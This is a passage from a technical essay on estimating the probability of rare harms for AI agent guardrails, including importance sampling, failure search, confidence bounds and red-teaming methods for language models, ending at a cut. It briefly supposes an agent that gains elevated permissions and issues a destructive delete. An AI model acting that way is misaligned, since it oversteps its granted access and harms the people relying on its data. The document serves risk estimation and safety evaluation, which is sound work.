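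Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the variance check will very probably declare convergence, whatever the distributions are. The sample size in their proof is far too large to use in practice (about 10³⁰³ draws for a tolerance of 0.1), but they also give a more practical numerical example. They used 100 fair coin flips as the proposal for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated a quantity whose true value is exactly 1. Over as many as a million draws, the estimated standard deviation was a misleading measure of the actual error.

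They suggest instead measuring the largest single draw's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs, and accepting the sample if that share is below, say, 1%. In the shop example the share is about 0.1%, so the run passes. Their paper contains a similar counterexample, in which half of the true probability is on a single point that the sampler rarely draws. They still expect the check to work in many natural problems, which may be right, but a guardrail also has to handle the others.

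Plain sampling draws outcomes with the world model's own probabilities, so 10,000 draws without a lost payment would be good evidence that lost payments are rare. If the draws come from the proposal instead, the same result shows only that the proposal rarely produces lost payments.

### Fast predictors trained on the samples

Few systems could run 10,000 simulations before every action, so developers can instead simulate many actions in advance and train a fast model to predict the results. The guardrail then uses only the fast model, which also misses any failures the simulations missed.

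Suppose the shop trains a model to recognise harmful outcomes, using 100,000 simulated migrations. Plain sampling would supply about 99 examples of lost payments and one full disk. The proposal would supply 50,000 full disks and, in nine training sets out of ten, no lost payments. The trained model would probably be excellent at spotting a disk about to fill up. But it would have no examples showing that a billing job running during the migration is dangerous, so its prediction for such a night would depend on which training examples the night happened to resemble. If the engineers test the model on another batch from the same proposal, it will score very well, because that batch will probably contain no lost payments either.

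Going back to plain sampling for the training data fixes the gap only if the harm is common enough. Yang and colleagues point out that an event with probability p occurs about once in 1/p simulations, so learning to score it is also a rare-event problem. At the shop's threshold, each harmful example takes about 10,000 simulations.

The shop could instead train the model on finished estimates, one per action, but the result then depends on how it measures training error. Suppose it has estimates for 1,000 very similar migrations, of which about 990 are 0.00001 and about ten are 0.1. A model that minimises squared error learns the average, which is close to the true 0.001. Risks that differ by factors of a thousand are easier to fit on a logarithmic scale, but a model trained that way learns about 0.000011. Removing the ten high values as outliers gives roughly the same result. If the proposal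 cannot reach lost payments at all, the estimates contain no high values and no choice of error measure will help.

Arief and colleagues build a classifier into their estimator to learn where failures lie from an initial batch of simulations. They note that any error in the learned boundary could leave out an important region without anyone noticing. To prevent this, the classifier marks as dangerous everything it cannot rule out. The result is an upper bound on the risk, and a poor classifier makes that bound too high instead of too low.

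The guarantee requires orthogonal monotonicity, which roughly means that if some conditions cause a failure, pushing any of them further in the same direction must never make the outcome safe again. Full disks fit this requirement well, because adding data to a full disk does not help. Lost payments don't fit it, because a billing job that starts before the script copies the table does no harm, one that starts between the copying and the deletion loses payments, and one that starts after the new table is in use may be harmless again. The shop would therefore have no guarantee for the region where payments are lost.

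### When the estimate comes out too high

Delecki and colleagues found that estimates were usually too low, but not always. They ran two older importance-sampling methods, one of them from Corso and colleagues, on four simulated systems. Seven of the eight average estimates were too low, by as much as 91%. The cross-entropy method gave the only high average, on a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. Its estimates there averaged 63% too high, with a spread of 175 points. Plain sampling gave estimates that were 15% to 39% too high on three of the four systems, though each time the spread was larger than the error. These are averages over ten trials, run by researchers who were promoting a better method, so they only suggest a tendency to underestimate.

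A rare draw with a huge weight can produce an overestimate, as in the 1% of runs that report 0.1. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives an example in which the weights have infinite variance and the estimate still makes large jumps after 100,000 draws. In the shop example, the overestimate leads to the right decision because the migration really is too dangerous. But if the probability of lost payments were only 0.00004, the total risk would be 0.00005, half the threshold. The estimate would still be 0.00001 in 99% of runs, and the guardrail would correctly approve the migration. In the other 1%, the estimate would be about 0.004 and the guardrail would refuse, wasting 0.5 units on average. An underestimate leads to a false approval only if the true risk is above the threshold.

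Plain sampling can cause false refusals in the same way. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000 and the guardrail takes 10,000 draws, about 10% of runs include a harmful outcome. A single harmful outcome raises the estimate to 1 in 10,000, so the guardrail refuses.

The harm labels can also push the estimate up. Suppose the language model that labels the simulated outcomes wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless ones as harmful. Almost every outcome is harmless, so this adds about 0.001 to the estimate for every action, and the guardrail refuses even an action with no risk. A labeller that gives probabilities has the same effect if it never goes below 0.001. Missed harms matter much less, since overlooking a tenth of the real harms lowers the estimate by only a tenth. To let through an action with a true risk of 1 in 100,000, the labeller must wrongly flag fewer than about 9 in 100,000 harmless outcomes.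 A guardrail that refuses nearly everything may therefore have an overcautious labeller, so its refusals are not evidence that its sampler covers the failure regions.

A common variant of importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, can overestimate risk in a less obvious way. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe it as the alternative when the true probabilities are known only up to a constant factor. If this variant cannot sample some of the harmless outcomes, it estimates the risk among only the outcomes it can sample. Suppose the waiting theory is correct, the true risk is 0.00001, and disks fill up only on the busiest 2% of nights. A builder who simulates only those nights and divides by the sum of the weights will get 0.0005, which is fifty times too high and five times the threshold.

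Finally, the world model may be too pessimistic. If the test copy has a smaller disk than the live system, its disk will fill up more often, and even a good sampler will overestimate the real risk. But this pessimism does not make up for a poor proposal. Suppose the model doubles the probability of lost payments and the proposal stays the same. Lost payments still turn up once in a million draws, now with a weight of 1,980, and 99% of runs still give an estimate of 0.00001.

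## Searching for failures on purpose

If an engineer suspects the billing job, they could produce lost payments within minutes by starting the job on the test copy while the migration runs. Failure search automates this by optimising over an action's possible outcomes to find harmful ones, instead of waiting for random draws to hit them. Once a builder knows where the harm lies, they can design a proposal distribution that reaches it.

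The procedure has five steps:

1. Define harm as a yes/no event, as the shop does with H.
2. Choose a search signal, a number that changes as an outcome gets closer to harm, even while H is still 0.
3. Optimise the signal from many different starting points.
4. Keep every harmful outcome that turns up.
5. Build a proposal around those outcomes, draw from it, and estimate the probability of harm by importance sampling.

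Many search methods find failures without estimating how probable they are, but a guardrail needs that probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks.

### Choosing a signal

H is 0 for nearly every outcome, so it cannot show which of two safe outcomes is closer to harm. For collision avoidance, the usual signal is the miss distance, the closest that two vehicles come to each other. In the survey's aviation example, a near mid-air collision happens when two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. H is 0 for both a simulated flight with a miss distance of 700 feet and one with 5,000 feet, but the search should pursue the conditions that led to the 700-foot miss.

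Two such distances the shop could use are the lowest amount of free disk space during the migration and the time between the billing job's last write and the script's copying of the table. Suppose a typical night has 40,000 megabytes free and a gap of 3,600 seconds, and the signal is the sum of the two numbers. The search can lower the sum by 40,000 by filling the disk but only by 3,600 by delaying the billing job, so it will probably fill the disk. The survey warns that quantities with larger numbers can dominate a signal, and it mentions rescaling them or scoring each one separately.

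Searching from different starting points also helps. Suppose nine in ten starting points lead to a full disk and one in ten leads to lost payments. A single search then misses the lost payments 90% of the time, 20 searches all miss them 12% of the time, and 44 searches all miss them 1% of the time. These proportions depend on the signal and the optimiser, not on how often each harm really occurs. These searches would find nine full disks for every case of lost payments, although lost payments are 99 times as likely.

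### Early work on aircraft, cars and simulated robots

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed and applied to aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the likeliest failure. A program learns by trial and error to control the random parts of a simulation. In a 2018 test of a self-driving car, described by Corso and colleagues, it controlled the movements of a pedestrian and the noise in the car's sensors, and earned a reward when the car hit the pedestrian. The survey by Corso and colleagues gives one way to write the quantity that such a search minimises:

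cost(x) = distance to failure, if x is safe
cost(x) = −p(x), if x is a failure

The search first approaches a failure and then looks for more probable ones, so engineers don't spend time on accidents that are extremely unlikely to happen. But Delecki and colleagues note that searches for individual failures, including adaptive stress testing, tend to converge on a single failure.

In the shop, even a perfect search for the most likely failure could be misleading. Suppose the disk always fills at the same point in the script, so a full disk is a single outcome with a probability of 0.00001. Payments can be lost in 1,000 different ways, depending on when the billing job writes, and each has a probability of 0.00000099. The full disk is the most likely single outcome, but lost payments account for 99% of the risk.

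In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested agents trained to drive a simulated car and control a simulated humanoid. The agents failed so rarely that random testing could miss their failures entirely. Versions from earlier in training failed much more often, so the researchers used those failures to train a predictor of how likely a situation is to cause a failure. They then tested the final agent in the situations the predictor rated most dangerous, and found failures in far fewer episodes than with random testing.

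They also reduced the computation needed to estimate the probability of failure by using the predictor to choose situations for importance sampling. Estimation is harder than search because it must account for every important kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first failure. If the predictor underestimates the danger of some situations, the estimated probability of failure is often too low as well.

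The shop could train a similar predictor on older, cruder migration scripts, which would help if the new script fails in the same ways. But if none of the old scripts deleted a table, none could have lost payments this way, and the predictor would not learn from them to flag an overlapping billing job.

### Turning found failures into a probability

Suppose the search has found both of the shop's failure regions. The engineers build a proposal that takes 45% of its draws from full disks, 45% from lost payments and 10% from the unmodified world model. In 10,000 draws, each region turns up about 4,500 times. A full disk has a weight of about 0.000022 and a case of lost payments about 0.0022, so the estimate is close to the true 0.001, with a relative error of about 1%. Plain sampling would need about 8 million draws to be as precise.

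Weighting each outcome by p(x) / q(x) works only if the world model can assign that outcome a probability. A scenario an engineer made up has no weight until someone can estimate how likely it is.

Covering several regions may also take several proposals. Corso and colleagues trained a single proposal on the simulated pendulum that can fall to the left or right. It found only one direction, and its estimates were 51% too low on average. When they used two proposals, each specialised in one direction and the average error fell to 4%. But they knew there were two ways to fall, and a guardrail's builder usually would not know how many proposals to use. The researchers' methods also failed in initial tests on problems where many random quantities act at each step.

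Delecki and colleagues replace the yes/no failure event with a gradual score while learning the proposal. An outcome exactly on the failure boundary counts as half a failure, one just short of it as slightly less, and a clearly safe one as almost nothing. This gives the learning procedure a signal to follow before the first real failure. The final probability estimate still uses the original yes/no event, so the smoothing affects only where the draws go. In their pendulum example, 200 draws from the learned proposal included falls in both directions, while 200 plain draws included none.

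A proposal can also stay too close to the examples it was trained on. Yang and colleagues trained a language model on its own highest-scoring outputs to make a rare event more common. The model concentrated on the outputs it had already produced, and the resulting estimates of the event's probability were far too low.

### Keeping some ordinary draws

The 10% of draws from the unmodified world model protects against failure regions that the search has missed. This is defensive importance sampling again, with a tenth of the draws kept ordinary instead of half:

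q_mix(x) = 0.1 p(x) + 0.9 q(x)

Since q_mix(x) is at least a tenth of p(x), the weight p(x) / q_mix(x) can never be above 10.

Suppose the search found only the full disk, and the shop is using the earlier proposal that produces lost payments once in a million draws. Without the mixture, a run of 10,000 draws misses lost payments about 99% of the time. With it, 1,000 of the draws are ordinary ones, and the chance of missing falls to about

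(1 − 0.00099)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

When a case of lost payments turns up, its weight is about 9.9 instead of 990. It adds about 0.00099 to the estimate, which is then close to the true risk, so the guardrail refuses. The guardrail now makes the right decision in about 63% of runs instead of 1%. The run still contains about 4,500 full disks, so the relative error for that region rises only from 1% to 1.1%.

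The software has to weight every draw by the whole mixture. If it instead weights each draw by the distribution it came from, a case of lost payments from the 90% part still has a weight of 990, and the weights are no longer capped.

A 37% chance of a false approval is still high. Raising the ordinary share to 30% lowers it to 5%, but the test could still miss rarer harms. The variance of the mixture's estimate is at most about what plain sampling would give with only the ordinary draws, which helps only if that many ordinary draws would have been enough. On the pendulum, with a failure probability of about 2 in 100,000, Corso and colleagues found no benefit from defensive importance sampling. One likely reason they give is that the ordinary draws never produced a failure.

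### Iterative Unalignment

In September 2026 Yang and colleagues published Iterative Unalignment, a method of searching for failures in language models. It estimates how often a model will produce a specified kind of output from a fixed prompt. The shop could use it if its world model were a language model that writes out what happens on the night of the migration.

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine these probabilities. The proposal in Iterative Unalignment is the same model with slightly altered parameters. Both versions can calculate the probability of any output, so the importance weight is exact:

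w(y) = product over all tokens of (original probability / proposal probability)

Small differences multiply. If the proposal halves the probability of every token in a 50-token output, the output's weight is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Older methods often use one score both to define the event and to guide the search. Yang and colleagues separate the two, because we can tell whether an agent deleted important data even if we can't measure how close it came. The ideal signal to guide the search would be the probability that harm will eventually happen, given the text so far. Calculating it for a ten-token output from a small model would mean summing over about 10⁴⁷ possible texts, and its value before the first token is the probability that the method is supposed to estimate.

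The method therefore uses a surrogate, a signal that only has to rise as the event becomes more likely. In the main tests, the event was that a chosen token appears somewhere in the output, and the surrogate was the average logarithm of the probability that the proposal gave this token at each step. It gives feedback even if the token never appears. Training takes 300 rounds. In each one, the current proposal writes 128 outputs, and the algorithm adjusts its parameters to increase the average of

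S(y) − λR(y)

Here S is the surrogate, R is a penalty for departing from the original model, and λ sets the penalty's strength. After training, the algorithm takes new draws from the finished proposal and uses only those for the estimate.

#### Why the penalty is needed

If r is the share of the proposal's draws that are harmful, the variance of an importance-sampling estimate, divided by the square of the true probability, is

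(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The chi-square divergence, χ², measures how far the mix of harms in the proposal differs from the true mix. For the shop's proposal that concentrates on full disks, r is 0.5. The first term is 1 and the second is about 980,000, so almost all the error comes from the wrong mix of harms. But a typical run contains only full disks, all with the same weight, so the χ² measured from it is 0.

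The method's penalty is instead the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over the proposal's own draws. It depends mostly on outcomes that the proposal draws often, so even a small batch is enough to measure it. In the shop, this penalty is about 5.1, and a typical run would give roughly that value. A proposal with the same 50% harm rate but with the two harms in their true proportions would have a penalty of only about 2.8. The penalty therefore favours the better proposal, but it can't lead training to a region that the surrogate misses.

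If λ is too small, the proposal collapses onto a few easy outputs and the estimate is much too low, while a λ that is too large leaves the event too rare to measure. The algorithm adjusts λ during training according to the effective sample size of the observed weights. This helps with tuning but cannot guarantee that the proposal covers unseen outputs.

#### Which surrogate errors matter most

A surrogate with low precision gives high scores to some harmless outcomes, and one with low recall gives low scores to some harmful ones. Yang and colleagues argue that only high recall is essential.

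Suppose the shop's surrogate rewards any activity on the payments table during the migration, including harmless reads, and only one draw in ten loses payments. The yes/no check counts the other nine as zero. A run of 10,000 draws still has 1,000 harmful ones, and if they have equal weights, the relative error is about 3%. Even if this surrogate misses the full-disk failure completely, the estimate is 0.00099 and the guardrail refuses. If a surrogate rewards only low disk space, every failure it finds is real, but it misses 99% of the risk.

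In a more realistic example, Yang and colleagues imagine an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate could simply reward the delete command. It would also favour attempts made without the necessary permissions, but it wouldn't exclude any case of the full event, because every such case includes the command.

The argument for recall follows from how the weights work, but there is less experimental evidence for it. The researchers trained a proposal to produce the word "connect" and tested it on five related events. The error was lowest when the event matched the surrogate, and grew when the event also allowed other words or required additional ones. They call the results preliminary.

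#### How accurate it is

Relative squared error is a poor measure here because an estimate of zero has an error of only 1, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. Yang and colleagues use the quantile log error instead. They repeat the estimate many times, calculate |log₁₀(estimate / true probability)| for each, and take the 95th percentile. A value of 1 means that at least 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. A zero estimate counts as an infinite error.

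The shop's estimate of 1 in 100,000, when the true risk is 1 in 1,000, has a log error of 2. Its squared relative error is only 0.98. Rare overestimates would reveal how unstable the estimator is, but 20 repeated runs would have an 82% chance of including none. The quantile log error would be about 2 whether or not the runs included one.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. The events had probabilities down to about 1 in a billion, and the researchers could calculate reference probabilities for all of them independently. For single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, the method needed about 1,100 draws to reach a quantile log error of 1, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method took about 37 minutes on one graphics processor,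 compared with an estimated 25 days for plain sampling. For events this rare, the method reduced computing time by an average of more than 800-fold at every level of accuracy shown.

The method helps less at the shop's threshold. For an event that required three words in a set order, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, it needed only 256 draws, against about 29,000 for plain sampling. Including training, though, it took more than twice as long as plain sampling. For events that required three words in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold, for an event with a probability of about 4 in a million. The researchers suggest that these events are harder because the proposal has to cover every order.

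Each proposal was trained for one event and one fixed prompt. Training took about three and a half minutes for ten-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and 45 minutes for Gemma-2, which would be a long wait before every action. The method seems better suited to checking in advance a few actions that an agent will repeat often. The company that had to keep its risk to 1 in 100 million per use would have a much stronger reason to use it than the shop.

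Accuracy also matters for a single decision. With only 128 draws after training, the average quantile log error for events below 1 in 10 million was about 1.2, a factor of about 15. If a guardrail underestimated risk by that factor, it would report 1 in 100,000 when the true risk was 1.5 in 10,000, which is above the shop's threshold.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method with one by Dorman and colleagues that uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes random changes to a sample one after another and accepts or rejects each. This version cuts an output at a random point, writes a new ending and favours changes that raise a score. Using about 38% more computing than Iterative Unalignment, it gave good estimates for an event with a probability of 6 in 10,000 and a reasonable estimate for one with a probability of 1 in 100,000. It found no cases of three rarer events and estimated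 their probability as zero.

The MCMC chains can still pass standard checks when this happens. The developers of the competing method ran the comparison and used one fixed schedule for every event. Dorman and colleagues also designed their method mainly to map the distribution of continuous scores. So the test does not prove that MCMC always fails for events this rare, but it suggests that a good search signal isn't enough if the sampler moves through the possible outputs in small steps.

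All these events were simple words or scores from a profanity filter, and the surrogates were deliberately informative. Yang and colleagues say that realistic failures are hard to test because nobody knows their true probabilities. The method also measures only the randomness in the model's output. If the shop's language model wrongly predicted that the billing job always waits, Iterative Unalignment would accurately estimate the tiny probability the model gives to lost payments, even if the real probability were much higher.

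### Found failures and empty searches

Finding a failure shows that harm is possible in the world model, but not how likely it is. With enough searching, a program might find a night when the power fails, the backup is corrupt and the billing job overlaps the migration, a combination with a probability of 1 in a trillion. A guardrail that refused every action with a known failure would refuse almost everything.

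Found failures can sometimes justify a refusal without any sampling, though. The probabilities of separate harmful outcomes add up, so the total risk is at least the sum for the outcomes found so far. If the billing job can lose payments in 1,000 ways, each with a probability of 0.00000099, finding any 102 of them shows that the risk is above 1 in 10,000, and the guardrail can refuse. It can't use the same sum to approve an action, because the sum leaves out the outcomes that nobody has found.

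Finding a failure also lets the engineers fix it. If they pause the billing job during the migration and check that it stays paused, payments can no longer be lost. The true risk falls to 1 in 100,000, and the shop can safely run the migration.

An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret. In their survey, Corso and colleagues write that a system is deemed safe if no failure turns up after "adequate exploration", but it is hard to know what is adequate. Suppose the shop installs a disk so large that it can't fill up, then searches a million simulated nights using free disk space as its only signal. The search may find nothing, because it keeps changing the amount of data and never moves the billing job, even though the risk is still 99 in 100,000. Further searches with the same signal would explore the same kinds of nights, so the million simulations are much weaker evidence of safety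 than a million ordinary draws, which do support an upper limit on the risk.

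## Bounding the risk when no failure was found

If a guardrail simulates an action N times and sees no harm, plain counting puts the risk at zero. A safer design instead uses an upper limit, the largest risk reasonably consistent with N harmless simulations, and approves the action only if that limit is below C.

### The zero-failure bound

If the draws are independent and each is harmful with probability p, all N are harmless with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

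(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the risk were above the limit, at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time.

In the shop example, 100 clean simulations of the migration put the upper limit on the risk at about 3%, and 10,000 put it at about 3 in 10,000. The guardrail refuses the migration in both cases, although it would have approved if it had simply counted failures. The shop needs about 30,000 clean simulations to bring the limit below 1 in 10,000. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting that many clean simulations would be about 1 in 10 trillion.

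Running 30,000 simulated migrations at three minutes each takes about two months on one test copy, or 15 hours on 100 copies. Lower thresholds need proportionally more simulations.

| Threshold | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million |
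| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

The formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a method from 1934 that works for any number of draws and failures. Engineers also use it outside AI. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) applies it to the stability of simplified simulation models and gets the same 3,000 samples for a risk of 1 in 1,000.

An auditor should check which interval the guardrail's software computes. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that two common methods, the bootstrap and Student's interval, can shrink to exactly zero when every draw is harmless, which repeats the original error. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the limit to about 3.7/N, so the shop would need 37,000 harmless draws instead of 30,000.

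The rule also refuses some acceptable actions. If the true risk is 1 in 100,000, a batch of 30,000 draws contains at least one harmful outcome 26% of the time, and the guardrail then refuses the action. The shop could instead plan for 47,400 draws and allow one failure, which cuts false refusals to about 8%. The shop has to choose the rule before it sees the results. If its software discarded every batch containing a failure and started again, it would approve an action right at the threshold more than half the time within 14 batches.

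A 95% limit is the sort of upper bound that Nichols and Zeckhauser criticized, and a risk-neutral owner needs the mean instead. If the owner initially considers every risk from 0 to 1 equally likely, the mean after N clean draws is 1 / (N + 2), so about 10,000 clean draws would bring it down to 1 in 10,000. The 95% limit requires about three times as many clean draws to reach the same value, but it requires no prior, so the owner and an auditor can agree on it even if they started with different beliefs about the risk.

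### When clean draws do not count

The bound requires independent draws from the distribution whose risk the guardrail is estimating. Suppose the shop has installed a disk too large to fill, so the only remaining harm is lost payments, with a probability of 99 in 100,000. The engineers still use the old proposal, which produces lost payments once in a million draws. There is a 97% chance that 30,000 draws from it will all be clean, in which case the formula gives a limit of 1 in 10,000. That limit is correct for the proposal, but the risk of the real migration is about ten times higher.

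If the engineers know the largest weight that any harmful outcome could have, they can multiply the limit by that weight to bound the real risk. Lost payments have a weight of 990 under this proposal, so 30,000 clean draws limit the real risk only to about 10%. If a tenth of the proposal's draws are ordinary ones, the largest weight is 10, and the shop needs 300,000 clean draws to get the same limit as from 30,000 clean ordinary draws.

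An adaptive search also breaks the bound, because each draw depends on the ones before it. The probability of finding harm changes as the search goes on, so there is no single p for the formula to limit. Draws can be dependent in less obvious ways. If the test copy replays the same recorded night every time, 30,000 runs amount to a single draw, for which the limit is 95%. The bound also holds only under the theory that the guardrail simulates, so it cannot correct for a wrong theory about the billing job.

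### Enclosing the failure region

Importance sampling needs far fewer draws. Deep-PrAE, a method from Arief and colleagues, uses a cautious classifier to define a larger set that contains every failure, then estimates that set's probability by importance sampling. This gives an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Its guarantee depends on orthogonal monotonicity, the condition that making a failure more extreme never makes it safe. It follows that if an outcome is safe, every outcome that is smaller in all coordinates is safe too. For a full disk, the coordinates could be the size of the new table and the amount that other programs write during the migration. If the script succeeds with a 60-gigabyte table while other programs write 30 gigabytes, it will also succeed on any night when both figures are lower. Each safe simulation therefore shows that a whole rectangle of nights is safe.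 The method treats every night outside these rectangles as a failure, including many that would have gone well.

Deep-PrAE takes a batch of outcomes from another search and labels each one safe or failed. It trains a neural network to separate them, then moves the network's cut-off until everything classed as safe lies inside the cleared rectangles. The remaining outcomes form an enlarged failure set. Deep-PrAE finds the most probable point in each part of this set and builds a proposal with one component centred on each point. Importance sampling with this proposal estimates the probability of the enlarged set. With enough draws, the estimate is unlikely to fall below the true risk by more than a chosen fraction.

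The rectangles would give a valid bound without the network, but their jagged outline produces too many points to cover. In a test with two random quantities, where the probability was as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴, both versions always gave bounds above the true probability. The version without the network gave bounds up to about a hundred times higher, and its relative error in the hardest case was over 500%, compared with about 40% with the network. The plain cross-entropy method found only one of the two important points and underestimated the probability by about half, even though its measured relative error mostly stayed below 5%. Deep-PrAE started from that method's poor samples and still produced a valid bound.

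Arief and colleagues also simulated an autonomous car following a human driver who changes speed at random every four seconds for a minute. They calculate that checking whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million would take their method about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. They describe this case only as close to meeting the monotonicity condition, so its bounds are supported by the experiment but not by a proof. The theory also assumes normally distributed randomness, although they expect it to extend to other distributions without heavy tails.

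The bound could be too low for the lost payments, which do not meet the condition. If the billing job's starting time is a coordinate, one safe night with a very late start would make all earlier times count as safe, including the dangerous ones. Arief and colleagues suggest converting such problems to coordinates that do meet the condition. The shop could use the number of payments that the job writes after the old table is copied and before it is deleted, since a larger number never makes the night safer. But engineers would already have to know about the failure to choose this coordinate.

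Deep-PrAE may also be unsuitable for a guardrail that gives only a yes/no harm label. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, write that it relies on systems with a numerical output and doesn't suit ones that report only failure or success. Its classifier does train on yes/no labels, so the restriction probably comes from the search that supplies the first samples, which usually needs a numerical signal.

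### Kinds of outcome nobody has seen yet

Software testers have a similar problem with bugs they haven't found. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to make it fail. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats a fuzzer like an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. Each input belongs to a species, defined, for example, by the path it takes through the code, and the tester wants to know how likely the next input is to belong to a species not seen before.

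The standard answer is the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of draws. To see why it works, suppose species i has probability pᵢ. It is missing from all n draws with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the average probability that the next draw brings something new is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The same species appears exactly once with probability n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up over all species and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimator:

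Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Corresponding terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ), so the estimator is on average very slightly too high. An undiscovered harm is one kind of new species, so its probability cannot exceed that of all new species together.

Suppose the shop has fixed both known failures and wants to know whether there is another that nobody thought of. The engineers simulate 30,000 ordinary nights without harm and group them by the sequence of warnings in the logs. If 12 sequences occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next night brings a new sequence is 12 in 30,000, or 4 in 10,000. Most new sequences would probably be harmless. The zero-failure bound from the same nights is only 1 in 10,000, so the Good–Turing estimate does not help the guardrail approve anything. But it also covers events that nobody has defined as harm, and an unfamiliar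 warning could lead an engineer to a kind of damage that H leaves out.

The estimator is also less precise than it looks at such low probabilities. According to *NOVA* (2026), the standard guarantees allow an additive error of about 1/√N. For 30,000 draws this is about 0.6%, nearly 60 times the shop's threshold, and reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would take around 100 million draws. The estimate also depends on how the engineers sort the nights. If they sort them only into harmful and harmless, a clean run has no species seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero again. If they include exact timestamps, every night is unique and the estimate is 100%.

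Real programs make the problem worse, since one run can cover many pieces of code. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program whose first run covers 23 new pieces, which gives a Good–Turing estimate of 23, though a probability can't exceed 1. The paper's estimator counts the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once, rather than the pieces themselves. On eight benchmark programs, its median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing error, and testers who used it to decide when to stop would have wasted about a seventh as much time as with Good–Turing. With a fixed random source, the Good–Turing estimate is too high. Overestimating the risk is a safe mistake for a guardrail, though it leads to more refusals.

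With an adaptive search, the estimate can instead be too low. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and generate further inputs from it. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) explains that this raises the probability of discovering a particular error during the campaign, so an estimate from earlier draws can understate the probability for the next one. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites evidence that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk in such campaigns. However, when Böhme ran one adaptive fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, the bias shrank as the campaigns grew longer. A guardrail that searches for only a few minutes before each action would benefit little from this.

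Even an accurate estimate applies only to the kind of inputs the fuzzer generates. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (2026) observes that how often a fuzzer hits a bug depends on the machine's randomness and does not reflect how people use the software. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the Good–Turing figure as the chance that an attacker finds a missed weakness, if the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. The shop's estimate has the same problem if its simulated nights differ from real ones.

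### Bounds for language models

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) bounds the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt in two ways. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives upper and lower limits at a chosen confidence level, assuming the answers are independent. The paper's new method gives a limit that is certain to hold, which is what "sound" means in the title, but it is only a lower limit.

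The method treats the model's possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. It searches branches that are fairly likely and on which the model's internal activations resemble those for known harmful answers. When the text so far counts as harmful, the search adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops exploring it. The total can never exceed the true probability of harm, because the only branches it leaves out are those the search hasn't reached. This holds even if the activations are a poor guide to harm. The method requires that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows, so it would not suit a definition under which a lost payment stops counting as harm if a later step restores it.

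The experiments allowed each method only 1,000 generated tokens. In one, a small Llama model answered a question about how to rob a bank. The search found harmful answers with a total probability of about 1 in 750,000, which is a lower limit on the probability of harm. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ran from zero to 10%, and that upper limit corresponds to only about 35 clean answers. If these were the results for the shop's migration, the guardrail could neither refuse nor approve it based on these limits, because the threshold lies between 1 in 750,000 and 10%.

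A lower limit, like the sum of the failures already found, can justify a refusal but never an approval. In principle, the same tree would also give a certain upper limit, equal to one minus the total probability of all complete answers known to be harmless. But to certify a risk below 1 in 10,000, the search would have to find harmless answers that make up more than 99.99% of the probability, which is infeasible for most long answers. A builder who wants an upper limit for a language model therefore still needs tens of thousands of independent samples.

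The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a more ambitious approach, estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure without finding any input that causes one. In its example, a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 separate quantities are all too large at once. If each quantity has its own feature that makes it too large, and each feature is active 1% of the time, the estimate is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, assuming the features are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 1 in 100. The center reports that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

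### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

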